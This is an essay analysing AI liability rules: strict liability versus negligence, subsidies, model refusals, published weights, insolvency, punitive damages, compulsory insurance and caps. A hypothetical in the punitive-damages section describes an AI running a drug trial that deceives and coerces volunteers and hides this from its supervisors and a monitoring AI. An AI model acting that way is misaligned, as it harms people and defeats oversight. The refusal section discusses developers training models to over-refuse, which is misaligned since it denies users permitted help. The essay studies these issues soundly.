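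### A release that helps outsiders

Suppose the release in the earlier example, which is worth $5m to the developer, also brings $3m of benefit to people who pay nothing for it. The release still costs society $6m ($2m of testing and $4m of expected harm), but its total benefit is now $8m, so society would gain $2m. The developer's own costs and benefits haven't changed, so it still releases under negligence but not under strict liability.

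With a $3m subsidy, the developer would go ahead with the release under strict liability, because it would then receive $8m. Any subsidy above $1m would be enough in this case, but a subsidy equal to the outside benefit leads to the right decision whatever the release is worth to the developer.

Negligence does worse when outsiders gain little. If they gained only $500,000, the release would bring society $5.5m and cost it $6m, and the developer would still go ahead. Negligence can also stop a good release, if the developer's own share of the value is too small to cover the testing:

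| Value to developer | Benefit to outsiders | Net gain to society | Strict liability | Negligence | Strict liability with a subsidy equal to the outside benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | $3m | $2m | No release | Release | Release |
| $5m | $0.5m | –$0.5m | No release | Release | No release |
| $1m | $6m | $1m | No release | No release | Release |

Negligence works like a $4m subsidy to the developer, because victims bear the $4m of harm that remains after reasonable care. That subsidy is the right size only if outsiders happen to gain $4m. If two systems help outsiders equally, the one that remains more harmful after reasonable care gets the larger subsidy.

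Shavell gives the example of a blasting firm that does $5,000 of harm on each job and brings $1,000 of benefit to outsiders, perhaps by employing people who would otherwise cause trouble at home or commit crimes. The price of each job should rise by $4,000 to reflect the net harm. Strict liability raises it by $5,000, while negligence doesn't raise it. Strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy per job produces the correct increase. Shavell accepts that without a subsidy either rule could be better, with the case for strict liability growing stronger the larger the harm is relative to the outside benefit.

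### Whether an activity should pay its way

An older answer to the objection is that a business that can't cover the harm it does should close. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English court held that a person who uses a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it causes. If the person's earnings from the machine wouldn't cover that damage, the use was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed".

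This is economically correct only if the owner's reward equals the machine's full value. In the first row of the table, the developer's reward is $1m less than the cost, yet the public gains $2m. Weil similarly writes that strict liability, properly applied, would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. That also holds only for benefits the developer receives or is rewarded for.

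The court also thought that the loss should not fall on the community or the injured person, and that reasoning still applies when the benefits go to other people. Under negligence, the people who suffer the $4m of harm bear that loss so that others can enjoy $3m of benefits. The woman with the broken hip would in effect be subsidising a service for strangers. A tax-funded subsidy would spread that cost over everyone.

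The subsidy also doesn't reduce the developer's incentive to be careful. With a $3m subsidy, a strictly liable developer would release the system and have the test logs read closely, which prevents $500,000 more harm than it costs. Society would gain $2.5m. Under negligence, the developer would release the system without the close reading, and society would gain $2m.

Weil therefore wants governments to reward the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that produce them. He thinks it makes sense to let developers avoid paying for some of the harm they cause only if making them pay would prevent more benefit to other people than harm to them, and if there is no more precise way to reward the benefit. He expects that if developers can make their systems much safer without making them much less useful, strict liability will mostly lead them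 to do that. He also notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to such subsidies, though he accepts that people can dispute whether the money is well targeted.

A judge can choose a liability rule but can't pay a subsidy. Ramakrishnan argues that until a legislature sets up a suitable scheme, a court that cares about incentives has good reason not to impose strict liability on activities that benefit outsiders. He doubts that officials could run such a scheme even for cars, and expects AI to be harder because nobody can list its uses in advance. His advice to courts seems sound if the outside benefits are large compared with the residual harm. But the blasting firm also benefits outsiders, and there strict liability on its own misses the right price by $1,000, while negligence misses by $4,000. Nobody has comparable figures for a frontier model.

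Ramakrishnan also warns against asking whether AI as a whole is worth having. Fully autonomous agents might do more harm than good while medical diagnosis tools do the opposite, and a broad liability rule will affect both.

### Answers a model refuses to give

A subsidy for releasing a model doesn't determine how the model will behave in use. Developers can shape that behaviour in some detail by training the model on examples of good answers and writing principles for it to follow. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever somebody uses an answer to harm themselves, it may train the model to refuse far too often.

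His second example concerns code that a user could turn against somebody else. Suppose people ask a model for a program that scans a network for weak points. Most want to protect their own networks, but one in 10,000 breaks into somebody else's and does $50,000 of damage, so the expected harm is $5 per request. Each program is worth $8 on average, so society gains $3 from each answer. But the developer collects only $1 of that $8. If it is strictly liable for the harm, it loses $4 per answer, so it has the model refuse. A $3m grant would not change the developer's decision, because the developer would receive the money whether or not the model answered.

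Paying the developer $7 for each program would work in theory, but an official would have to know which answers qualified and what they were worth, and stop the developer from collecting $7 for programs nobody needed. Ramakrishnan thinks legislatures are unlikely to enact such a narrowly targeted subsidy, and that they may be right not to. He also considers paying developers afterwards, as part of the lawsuits against them. That would amount to a state compensation scheme, and he thinks it makes no sense to require victims to win a tort case before they can claim from it.

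Under negligence, the developer would be liable only if answering was unreasonable, so in theory it would keep its $1 and let the model write the program. Ramakrishnan admits that mistaken verdicts, legal costs and pressure to settle would make developers too cautious under this rule as well. Judges can reduce the problem by dismissing weak claims early, for instance by ruling that the developer owed no duty of care. He cites *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), in which California's highest court treated the consequences for the community as relevant to whether a duty exists.

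Screening users can sometimes cost a developer less than refusing requests. Suppose the developer could check users' identities for 30 cents a request, and this kept out nine in ten attackers. The expected harm would fall to 50 cents, and the developer would make 20 cents on each answer even under strict liability. Since February 2026, OpenAI has let users verify their identity to get access to higher-risk security work. Such checks support Weil's view that developers can often reduce harm without giving up much of the benefit. They help less with the medicine question, because the person asking may be the one at risk and may not know it yet.

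The developer may also be able to collect more of the value. If it could charge $6, it would provide the program under strict liability without a subsidy. Developers also know that customers may leave if a model refuses too often. Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models compare a good model to a friend with a doctor's knowledge, who speaks frankly instead of giving "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". The objection is therefore strongest when users pay a flat fee or nothing, or when most of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers. Flat fees are common, and sellers can rarely charge each customer what a product is worth to them. Shavell makes the same point about a railway that starts serving a town, where residents may gain more than the railway earns.

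Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability could distort which markets developers enter. Because some users of consumer chatbots have mental health problems, a developer might prefer to sell equally profitable services to businesses. But if consumer chatbots do more harm for the same profit, a developer should take that into account. The choice is distorted only to the extent that consumers also gain more from chatbots than they pay for them.

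The objection is weakest when a model plainly malfunctions. Nobody benefits when a chatbot urges a user to commit suicide, so no one loses anything useful if the developer suppresses that behaviour. Ramakrishnan accepts that strict liability could be justified in such cases, if courts defined them carefully.

### Misuse of useful abilities

Many harms involving general-purpose models will happen because someone chose to misuse one. Ramakrishnan describes a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal its contents, and another that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malicious software to many more computers. A completely general rule of strict liability would make both developers pay. Ramakrishnan finds that outcome implausible and expects almost every court to reject it.

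Strict liability would give developers a reason to make their AI teach less well, since that would be the surest way to avoid liability. An AI that can teach honest programmers can also teach a thief, and the developer often can't tell them apart. With the network scanner, the developer could at least look more closely at the few people asking for it.

American courts already protect sellers in comparable situations, even from negligence claims. According to the third *Restatement*, car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers hold valid driving licences, even though some customers will foreseeably drive badly. Under the *Restatement*, judges should also consider public policy before they let a jury decide whether a shop chose its gun buyers carelessly.

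Some people in the industry would go further and exempt the makers of general-purpose models altogether. In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argued that liability should apply to specific applications that meet particular customers' needs, and not to the underlying technology. Ramakrishnan considers this indefensible. He thinks, for example, that a developer should potentially be liable if its model gives a distressed user information that helps him kill himself, and the developer had failed to install readily available monitoring that would have detected his distress.

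Few supporters of strict liability want a rule broad enough to cover the programming tutor. Rhode Island's SB 358 would not make the tutor's developer strictly liable, because the user intended the theft. Proposals to limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities would also exclude the email tool. These examples are good reasons to write a strict liability statute narrowly, but not to exempt the developer of a delivery robot whose software fails on its own.

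### Changes made by somebody else

Companies and universities often adapt a developer's model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. In Ramakrishnan's example, a university carelessly fine-tunes a copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases, and the model misdiagnoses a patient. He would hold the university liable, but not the developer unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness.

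The university decides how to train its version and can test it on real cases, so it is better placed than the developer to prevent the mistake. If it has to pay, it already has a reason to take care. The developer might earn very little from the tool, so making it pay as well could lead it to stop supplying universities, and patients with rare diseases would lose the tool. The developer can still help prevent harm, for example by choosing its partners sensibly and warning them about known weaknesses, and negligence law can require it to do so.

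Courts have faced a similar question with component parts. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court doubted that the maker of a non-defective component could insure against the unknowable risks of every product that might use it. Ramakrishnan thinks the concern is at least as strong for general-purpose models. The developer of a system that only reads X-rays can imagine most of the ways someone might misuse or alter it, but a general-purpose model could be built into almost any product.

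### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. The developer can't see or stop this, and under a broad strict liability rule it would owe damages for the resulting harm. It also earns little from many of the benefits. Ramakrishnan says that independent researchers generally need the weights to study how a model works inside, and that open release can stop a few large companies from controlling the technology.

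In the earlier example, hosting the model cost society $3.64m, while publishing its weights cost $6m because the developer could no longer contain an accident. Publishing is therefore better for society only if it benefits outsiders by at least $2.36m more than hosting does. A strictly liable developer that earns the same from both versions will host the model even when the extra benefit is $10m. Under negligence, if the developer has no duty to contain accidents, it might publish even when the extra benefit is close to zero. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* identifies the same weakness in negligence generally, which does too little to discourage a careful owner from choosing a rottweiler over a poodle.

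Ramakrishnan argues that once many models can attack computer networks, publishing another one may help defenders more than attackers. In 2024, the US government's cybersecurity agency said security specialists generally agree that publishing security tools does more good than harm. Ramakrishnan says it is an open question whether this also holds for AI models.

Publishing model weights can also harm third parties in ways that no liability rule would capture. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its models to build a biological weapon. But if Chinese developers caught up by learning from Meta's model, and OpenAI hurried to stay ahead and released a system that injured somebody, no court would trace that injury back to Meta. Weil concludes that some direct regulation of open release may be necessary. A subsidy for published weights would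 have the same problem, because officials would have to weigh these untraceable harms against benefits that are just as hard to measure.

### Liability and innovation in other industries

The main studies of liability and innovation compare more liability with less, not strict liability with negligence. Most also measure research spending, patents or new products rather than benefits to other people, and an invention can earn its maker a lot without helping anyone else much.

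Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared what large American firms paid for product liability in the 1980s with their research intensity, the share of their resources that went into research and development. For the average firm, liability costs raised research intensity by 15 per cent. The effect was positive at low and moderate costs and negative at very high ones. It appeared more in research on products than on manufacturing processes, which fits the idea that firms were redesigning their products to avoid lawsuits.

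This is a correlation across firms at one period, so it may only show that firms that do more research make riskier products. Still, it is evidence against the claim that liability always suppresses innovation. It is less reassuring about AI, because a developer of general-purpose AI that had to pay for every misuse might well face liability high enough to reduce innovation.

The clearest evidence of harm to innovation comes from medical implants. In 1990, Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed a similar course, and suppliers began refusing to sell materials to makers of all kinds of implants. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) measured the effect using American patent applications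 from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants and compared patents for other implants with patents for other medical devices. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to patents for the other devices.

Demand for implants might have fallen anyway once patients heard about the failures, so Galasso and Luo compared American firms with foreign ones, which faced similar demand but could more easily buy polymers abroad. American implant patents fell relative to foreign ones. The suppliers' own polymer patenting didn't fall noticeably, because implants were a small part of their business. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1bn a year or more, without subtracting any gain from fewer faulty implants. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually four or five years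 later.

The implant case seems the most relevant to AI. A start-up that builds a medical tool on a large developer's model may be unable to pay damages, which leaves the developer as the obvious defendant. If medical customers provide only a small part of its revenue, the developer may forbid medical uses. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where this could happen. The comparison is imperfect because DuPont sold a general-purpose material, while an AI developer largely determines how the finished product behaves. An exemption as wide as the one in 1998 would remove the developer's reason to take precautions that only it can take.

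Lawsuits against device makers had a milder effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a major set of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40 per cent less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. Other firms' applications in that category also fell, but by less. Applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, other categories were unaffected, and the firms' patenting didn't slow. A seven-year slowdown might harm AI developers much more, since they replace their models within months. The developer of a general-purpose model also has no neighbouring category to move its effort into.

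Vaccines fit the objection more closely, because a vaccinated person also protects people who never paid for the dose. Ramakrishnan thinks liability, including strict product liability, probably drove some vaccines off the market or reduced their production. In 1986, Congress created a scheme that compensates people injured by childhood vaccines without requiring proof of fault. A tax on the vaccines funds the scheme, which also limits lawsuits against manufacturers. Ramakrishnan quotes the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who wrote in 2015 that shielding manufacturers had revived the market, that research had flourished, and that several new vaccines had been approved.

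Galasso and Luo report that in 2004 the economist Amy Finkelstein studied three policies meant to increase the use of existing vaccines, including the compensation scheme, and found a 2.5-fold rise in clinical trials of new ones. The other two policies raised demand in different ways, so the figure doesn't show how much of the rise came from protection against lawsuits.

The vaccine scheme covers a short list of products that regulators have approved and doctors recommend, and injuries that researchers have studied for decades. A government could do something similar for an approved diagnostic model by taxing each use and compensating patients harmed by the model's errors. This would be much harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody could list the uses that deserve protection or say which injuries resulted from them.

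## What happens when the harm is larger than the developer can pay?

A developer can't lose more than it owns, so any harm beyond that amount costs it nothing. A defendant that can't pay the full damages is called judgment-proof. Even a company with billions of dollars is judgment-proof if its AI system could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell analysed this problem in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose a strictly liable injurer has assets of y, and an accident would do greater harm, h. If the injurer spends x on care, the probability of an accident is p(x). The injurer's expected cost is then x + p(x)y, while society's is x + p(x)h. The injurer generally spends too little on care because it acts as though the accident would do only y of harm.

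In the earlier example, a release worth $5m could cause a $100m accident, and a $2m testing programme would cut the risk from 10% to 4%. Suppose the developer has only $30m. If it skips the tests, it expects to lose 10% of $30m, or $3m. If it runs them, it pays $2m and expects to lose another $1.2m, for a total of $3.2m. Under strict liability, it therefore releases the system untested.

Under negligence, the same developer runs the tests if courts require them. The $2m programme costs less than the $3m the developer would expect to lose without testing, and a developer that has paid for it owes nothing after an accident. Testing therefore removes the developer's risk of losing its $30m, whereas under strict liability it only reduces that risk.

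The comparison changes with the developer's wealth:

| Developer's assets | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $20m | Releases without testing | Releases without testing |
| $20m to $33m | Releases without testing | Tests and releases |
| $33m to $75m | Tests and releases | Tests and releases |
| More than $75m | Doesn't release | Tests and releases |

The release costs society $6m even with testing, so it would be best if the developer held it back. Only strict liability leads to that outcome, and it does so for any developer with more than $75m, even one that couldn't pay the whole $100m. Negligence is better only when the developer has between $20m and $33m.

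A developer that can't pay for all the harm also has less reason to contain an accident. In the containment example, the developer could spend $1m to reduce the loss from $100m to $40m. A developer with only $30m would lose everything either way, so it would save nothing by spending the $1m.

### Whether negligence works better near insolvency

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence often gives better incentives than strict liability when a developer faces bankruptcy. He sees this as a reason against strict liability for catastrophic AI harm, whether from malfunction or misuse.

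In Ramakrishnan's first example, a developer with less than $1tn can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would do $1tn of damage and the other $5tn. The more dangerous release is more profitable, and a strictly liable developer chooses it because either disaster would bankrupt the company. Under negligence, the safer release might help persuade a jury that the developer had been careful. Ramakrishnan thinks even a modest improvement in the developer's chances of avoiding liability would be a significant incentive. If the developer had $500bn, it would give up as much as $500m in profit to improve those chances by 10 percentage points (10% of a 1% chance of losing $500bn).

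His second example includes the cost of precautions. A developer has $5bn, and its model could do $200bn of harm. Without any safety spending, the risk is 2%. The developer can choose between three safety regimes:

| Safety regime | Risk | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4bn | $100m |
| Basic ($10m) | 1% | $2.01bn | $60m |
| Advanced ($50m) | 0.5% | $1.05bn | $75m |
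| Comprehensive ($200m) | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

The comprehensive regime is best for society. A strictly liable developer chooses the basic one, because it counts only the $5bn it could lose.

Under negligence, the result depends on which regime courts require. If they require the advanced regime, the developer complies, because that costs $50m and it would expect to pay $60m if it stopped at the basic one. If they require the comprehensive regime, which costs $200m, the developer would rather be negligent and expect to pay $60m, so it adopts the basic regime, as it would under strict liability.

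A court that applied Hand's formula correctly would require the comprehensive regime, which costs $150m more than the advanced one and prevents another $800m of expected harm. Negligence therefore does better in this example only if courts require less care than they should. Weil expects courts to check only whether the developer followed industry practice, and a court that did so might do more good than one that worked out the best precautions.

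Ramakrishnan says negligence would give this developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive regimes, depending on how closely courts' judgments follow the reductions in risk. On his figures, that can't be right for the comprehensive regime. Even with no precautions, the developer has a 2% chance of losing $5bn, an expected loss of $100m, so no threat of damages could make it spend $200m to avoid that loss.

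A developer sure to lose in court with the basic regime would adopt the advanced one only if doing so raised its chance of winning to at least 60%. His proposed malfunction doctrine would make that threshold harder to reach. If the doctrine left the developer only a 10% chance of winning, the advanced regime would cost $72.5m, and the developer would go back to the basic one.

He also argues that under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that following the best safety practices offers some protection from bankruptcy. Under strict liability, the lawyer can't say that, so more decisions may fall to businesspeople and programmers who pay less attention to the danger. This seems plausible, though a strictly liable company's lawyer could still point out that fewer accidents mean fewer lawsuits.

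His claim holds best when an important precaution is cheap compared with the developer's assets, and when courts require that precaution and can tell whether the developer took it. It doesn't hold for very expensive precautions, and negligence doesn't discourage the release in either case. If the advanced regime is the legal standard, the developer goes ahead with any release worth more than $50m, although the release costs society over $1bn. Strict liability raises that threshold only to $60m.

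### Punitive damages after a near miss

Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't deter harm on this scale. After a large enough catastrophe, the developer would be bankrupt, and the courts might not be working. He would instead make developers pay for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it.

He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system meant to monitor it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue. The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal, and a similar system with more ambitious goals might have waited until it could do far more damage.

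Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10m in total, and the court finds that using the system also created a 0.2% chance of a $1tn catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2bn. Weil would have the court award each participant another $20m in punitive damages, so that the defendants pay for the $2bn as well as the $10m.

This award makes them pay the full $2bn in expectation only if, before they used the system, the lawsuit was certain to happen. If the chance of a near miss followed by a successful claim was only 10%, the expected award is $200m, a tenth of the expected harm from the catastrophe. The chance might well be low, because the system in this example was good at hiding what it had done and the victims might never have found out.

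The formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a summary that Weil wrote of his proposal, can correct for this. Each plaintiff's punitive damages, S, are:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is all the compensable harm that the defendant's conduct was expected to cause. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halved that kind of injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they would reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure over all the compensable harm.

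In the clinical trial, every participant suffered the same kind of injury, so EP/EA is 1. If the chance of the near miss was 10%, the expected compensable harm, CT, is 10% of $10m, or $1m. Under the formula, each participant receives $200m, for a total of $20bn. A 10% chance of paying $20bn has an expected cost of $2bn, so the defendants pay for the whole risk.

But when he explains how a court would find CT, Weil says it only has to estimate how much compensable harm the system has actually done. That is $10m, and the formula then gives the $20m each of his example. The two ways of measuring CT lead to very different results:

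| Chance of a near-miss lawsuit | Total award using actual harm | Expected payment | Total award using expected harm | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2bn | $2bn | $2bn | $2bn |
| 50% | $2bn | $1bn | $4bn | $2bn |
| 10% | $2bn | $200m | $20bn | $2bn |
| 1% | $2bn | $20m | $200bn | $2bn |

Courts that want to deter should therefore base awards on expected harm. But the awards then grow quickly, and the developer may not be able to pay them. A developer with $5bn could pay the $2bn award but not the $20bn one. If the chance of a near miss were 10%, it would expect to pay at most $500m (10% of its $5bn) for a $2bn risk.

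### When near misses are rare

Weil acknowledges two ways the proposal could fail, though he sees no strong reason to expect either. One is that catastrophes might come without warning. If developers and their insurers are confident that no smaller accident will happen first, they can ignore the threat of punitive damages. Even when there is a warning, it can lead to punitive damages only if a victim has a loss to sue over. The Medicare breach was arguably a warning, but it left almost nothing to sue over.

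The other problem is that the cheapest way to prevent small accidents might do little to prevent catastrophes. A developer could train its system to behave perfectly in clinical trials without making it less likely to deceive people elsewhere. In theory, the formula removes the incentive to do this. If the developer cut the chance of a near miss from 10% to 5% but left the risk of catastrophe unchanged, CT would halve and the award would double to $40bn, so the expected payment would still be $2bn.

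That works only if the developer can pay. The developer with $5bn would lose everything in either case, so halving the chance of a near miss would save it $250m. It would have a strong reason to prevent the accidents that reveal the danger, even without reducing the danger itself.

Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. American courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove in these cases. Courts are also reluctant to let punitive damages greatly exceed the compensation, and here they are 200 times as large. Weil makes the full proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), where he argues for allowing punitive damages without proof of malice or recklessness. He believes either state courts or legislatures could make this change.

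A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil calls this a formidable challenge, but points out that a regulator deciding how strict to be needs a similar estimate before anybody has seen the system fail. He suggests using tests of the model to judge whether it could cause particular catastrophes and how likely it is to do so.

He adds in the summary of the formula that the estimate must reflect what a reasonable person would have known when the company made its decision. The accident can help experts choose which dangers to examine, but it shouldn't raise the probabilities they give. Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment with the flooded bakery suggests that jurors who had just heard how an AI system deceived 100 patients would find that difficult.

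Each participant would receive $20.1m for a $100,000 injury. Weil's 2024 article suggests legislation to put part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. This would not change the developer's incentives, as long as victims still received enough to make suing worthwhile.

### Charging for the risk in advance

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) criticises the near-miss proposal and offers an alternative. Trout, an independent researcher, doubts that courts could find accidents closely connected to catastrophic risk, and expects their estimates to vary widely. A developer facing such unpredictable awards might consider good lawyers a safer investment than good safety research.

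Trout proposes that the government insure developers against disasters that private insurers can't cover, and charge them a fee for each large training run based on its risk. In the clinical trial example, a 0.2% chance of a $1tn catastrophe would mean a fee of $2bn, whether or not a near miss happened. The developer with $5bn could pay that, but not a $20bn award. Because the fee is due beforehand, it would work even for catastrophes after which the government could not compensate anyone.

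The risk is hard to find out because developers know the most about their own systems and would gain from understating it. Trout proposes a regular survey of experts, most of them independent, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates the risk and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, which under certain assumptions makes honesty the best strategy. Developers would take part, but the government could leave out a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

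Researchers have tested the method only a little, as Trout acknowledges. It rewards experts when their answers agree with other experts' answers in a particular way, and no one can check those answers against a record of AI catastrophes. If most experts shared the same mistaken belief, the fee would be wrong. Still, the developer would know the fee before training the model and could see which dangers to reduce to pay less.

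### Compulsory insurance

Another solution is to require developers to buy private insurance. Shavell's 1986 article explains why they have little reason to buy it voluntarily. In Ramakrishnan's example, insuring the full $200bn would cost the developer with the basic regime at least $2bn (1% of the total), most of which would buy protection for the victims. Without insurance, the developer expects to lose only $50m in damages.

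If the law required full insurance and the premium matched the risk, the developer would pay $2bn for cover with the basic regime, $1bn with the advanced one and $200m with the comprehensive one. The premium plus the cost of the regime would equal the cost to society in each case, so the developer would choose the comprehensive regime. It would also hold back any release worth less than $400m.

This depends on the insurer knowing which regime the developer uses. If every developer paid the same premium, none would save money by being careful. A fully insured developer would then adopt no safety regime, and the risk would be 2%, compared with 1% under strict liability without insurance. Trout finds a similar weakness in the fees that American nuclear operators paid the government for its protection. The government charged a fixed amount per unit of a plant's maximum power, so an operator could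 pay less by building a smaller plant, but not by running it more carefully.

Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. He thinks this would add a more cautious decision-maker, the insurer, which could refuse to cover a system it thought too dangerous. It would also make developers pay for risks immediately, rather than years later after a trial. A developer could not deploy its system unless it found affordable insurance or persuaded investors to put up enough money instead.

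Insurance may also correct for overconfidence. According to Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger, because they move ahead while others hesitate. They can't ignore an insurer that asks for $1bn. But insurers could have the same problem if they compete for customers, because the one that most underestimates the risk will offer the lowest price. Trout notes that insurers tend to add a charge for uncertainty, probably to guard against this.

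### Capped liability on the nuclear model

The second of Trout's 2024 papers recommends limited, strict and exclusive liability for the developers of the most capable models, backed by compulsory insurance. This liability would apply only to what Trout calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. "Limited" means the law caps the damages, and "exclusive" means victims can claim only from the developer.

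The model is the Price-Anderson Act, which requires nuclear operators to carry insurance up to its cap on liability. The public in effect bears any loss above the cap. Trout argues that insurers couldn't cover AI catastrophes at a reasonable price without a cap. Trout adds that exclusive liability would also keep premiums down by reducing litigation and the number of policies one disaster could affect.

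Trout argues that a legal cap on damages, combined with compulsory insurance, can strengthen deterrence if the cap is higher than the limit bankruptcy already puts on what a developer can pay. Ramakrishnan's figures support this. If the law capped damages at $40bn and made the developer insure for that amount, with a premium that matched the risk, the developer would pay $410m with the basic regime, $250m with the advanced one and $240m with the comprehensive one. It would choose the comprehensive regime, although the cap was only a fifth of the possible harm. Any cap above $37.5bn would have the same effect.

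The cap still affects whether the developer goes ahead with a release. The comprehensive regime costs society $400m, but the capped developer pays only $240m, so it would go ahead with releases worth between $240m and $400m that it should have held back. Trout accepts something like this, arguing that a cap far above $200bn would probably reduce how much AI developers build without making them more careful. People who support strict liability because it discourages activities that aren't worth their risks would see that reduction as a benefit. Trout puts more weight on the outside benefits of AI and so wants premiums to stay affordable.

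The table compares the rules when the harm is $200bn and the developer has $5bn:

| Rule | Safety regime the developer chooses | Amount victims receive after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability without insurance | Basic | $5bn |
| Negligence requiring the advanced regime | Advanced | $0 |
| Negligence requiring the comprehensive regime | Basic | $5bn |
| Strict liability capped at $40bn, with insurance | Comprehensive | $40bn |
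| Strict liability with full insurance | Comprehensive | $200bn |

In this example, victims receive nothing where a negligence rule improves safety. Under strict liability, an uninsured developer would pay them 2.5 cents for each dollar of loss, and an insured one with a $40bn cap would pay 20 cents. Someone who mainly wants victims to be compensated would therefore accept a cap if it led insurers to offer cover, and would want the government or a compensation fund to pay the rest. Someone who mainly wants deterrence doesn't need victims to receive the other $160bn, but wants the developer to pay in some way for the risk of causing that loss.

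Weil's view that such a cap makes sense only for compensation seems too strong. In this example, the capped rule leads to more care than uncapped strict liability does for an uninsured developer, so someone who cares only about deterrence should prefer it. His objection is right if the alternative is full insurance, or if lawmakers set the cap so low that developers could ignore the worst outcomes. With a $20bn cap, the developer would return to the advanced regime.

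He also thinks nuclear power is a poor comparison. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so the public can rely on safety rules while the law limits liability. Nobody knows how to write rules that would make every future AI system safe, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear the most extreme risks. Trout sees the same uncertainty as a reason for the cap, since insurers charge heavily for risks they can't estimate.

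Exclusive liability would also let other careless parties, such as a university that adapted a model badly, avoid paying. Trout relies on research suggesting that developers are usually in the best position to prevent harm, and that users can do less as systems become more autonomous. The argument is weaker for a hospital that could disconnect its own machines, though Trout would still reduce damages for claimants who failed to limit their losses.

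### Whether insurers would make developers safer

Trout expects insurers to do more than set prices. Catastrophic AI accidents are too rare for insurers to estimate the risk from past claims, so they would have to study how such accidents could happen and inspect the developers they covered. They would probably have to pool their money to offer enough cover. A single pool would benefit from funding safety research, because no competitor could use the results for free.

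Nuclear insurance works partly this way. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that is the only seller of some kinds of cover, employs specialist engineers to inspect plants. Nuclear companies also own a mutual insurer, which covers only members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute does its own inspections. It once told a company's board and the federal regulator that the company's managers had ignored its warnings, and the chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs.

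Insurers don't always supervise their customers so closely. Trout cites work by Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz on the obstacles that limit regulation by insurance. An insurer's safety research also helps its competitors, and customers may leave an insurer that interferes too much. Trout argues that these obstacles disappear if insurance is compulsory and only one pool sells it. But a pool without competitors can overcharge, and it may have little reason to inspect carefully if it can raise its prices instead. The nuclear industry also had a strong federal regulator throughout, so it is hard to tell how much of its safety came from insurance.

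### What insurers cover now

A law that requires developers to buy insurance can't easily force insurers to sell it. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, form CG 40 47 removes injury, property damage and harm such as defamation from a company's general liability insurance. CG 40 48 removes only harm such as defamation, and CG 35 08 applies to claims about products and completed work.

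Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". According to the blog post *The coverage gap*, AIG and Great American have also asked state regulators to let them exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to exclude them.

The withdrawal is only partial. *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), by Jones Day, a law firm that advises policyholders, says many ordinary policies still cover losses involving AI, such as accidents with self-driving cars. Some leading cyber insurers have added wording that expressly covers AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). But the limits for AI claims can be low, so a $5m policy might pay only $500,000 for one.

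Insurers worry most about many losses happening at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400m loss, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's mistake. If one fault affected every hospital that used a model, an insurer would have no premiums from unaffected hospitals to pay the claims with.

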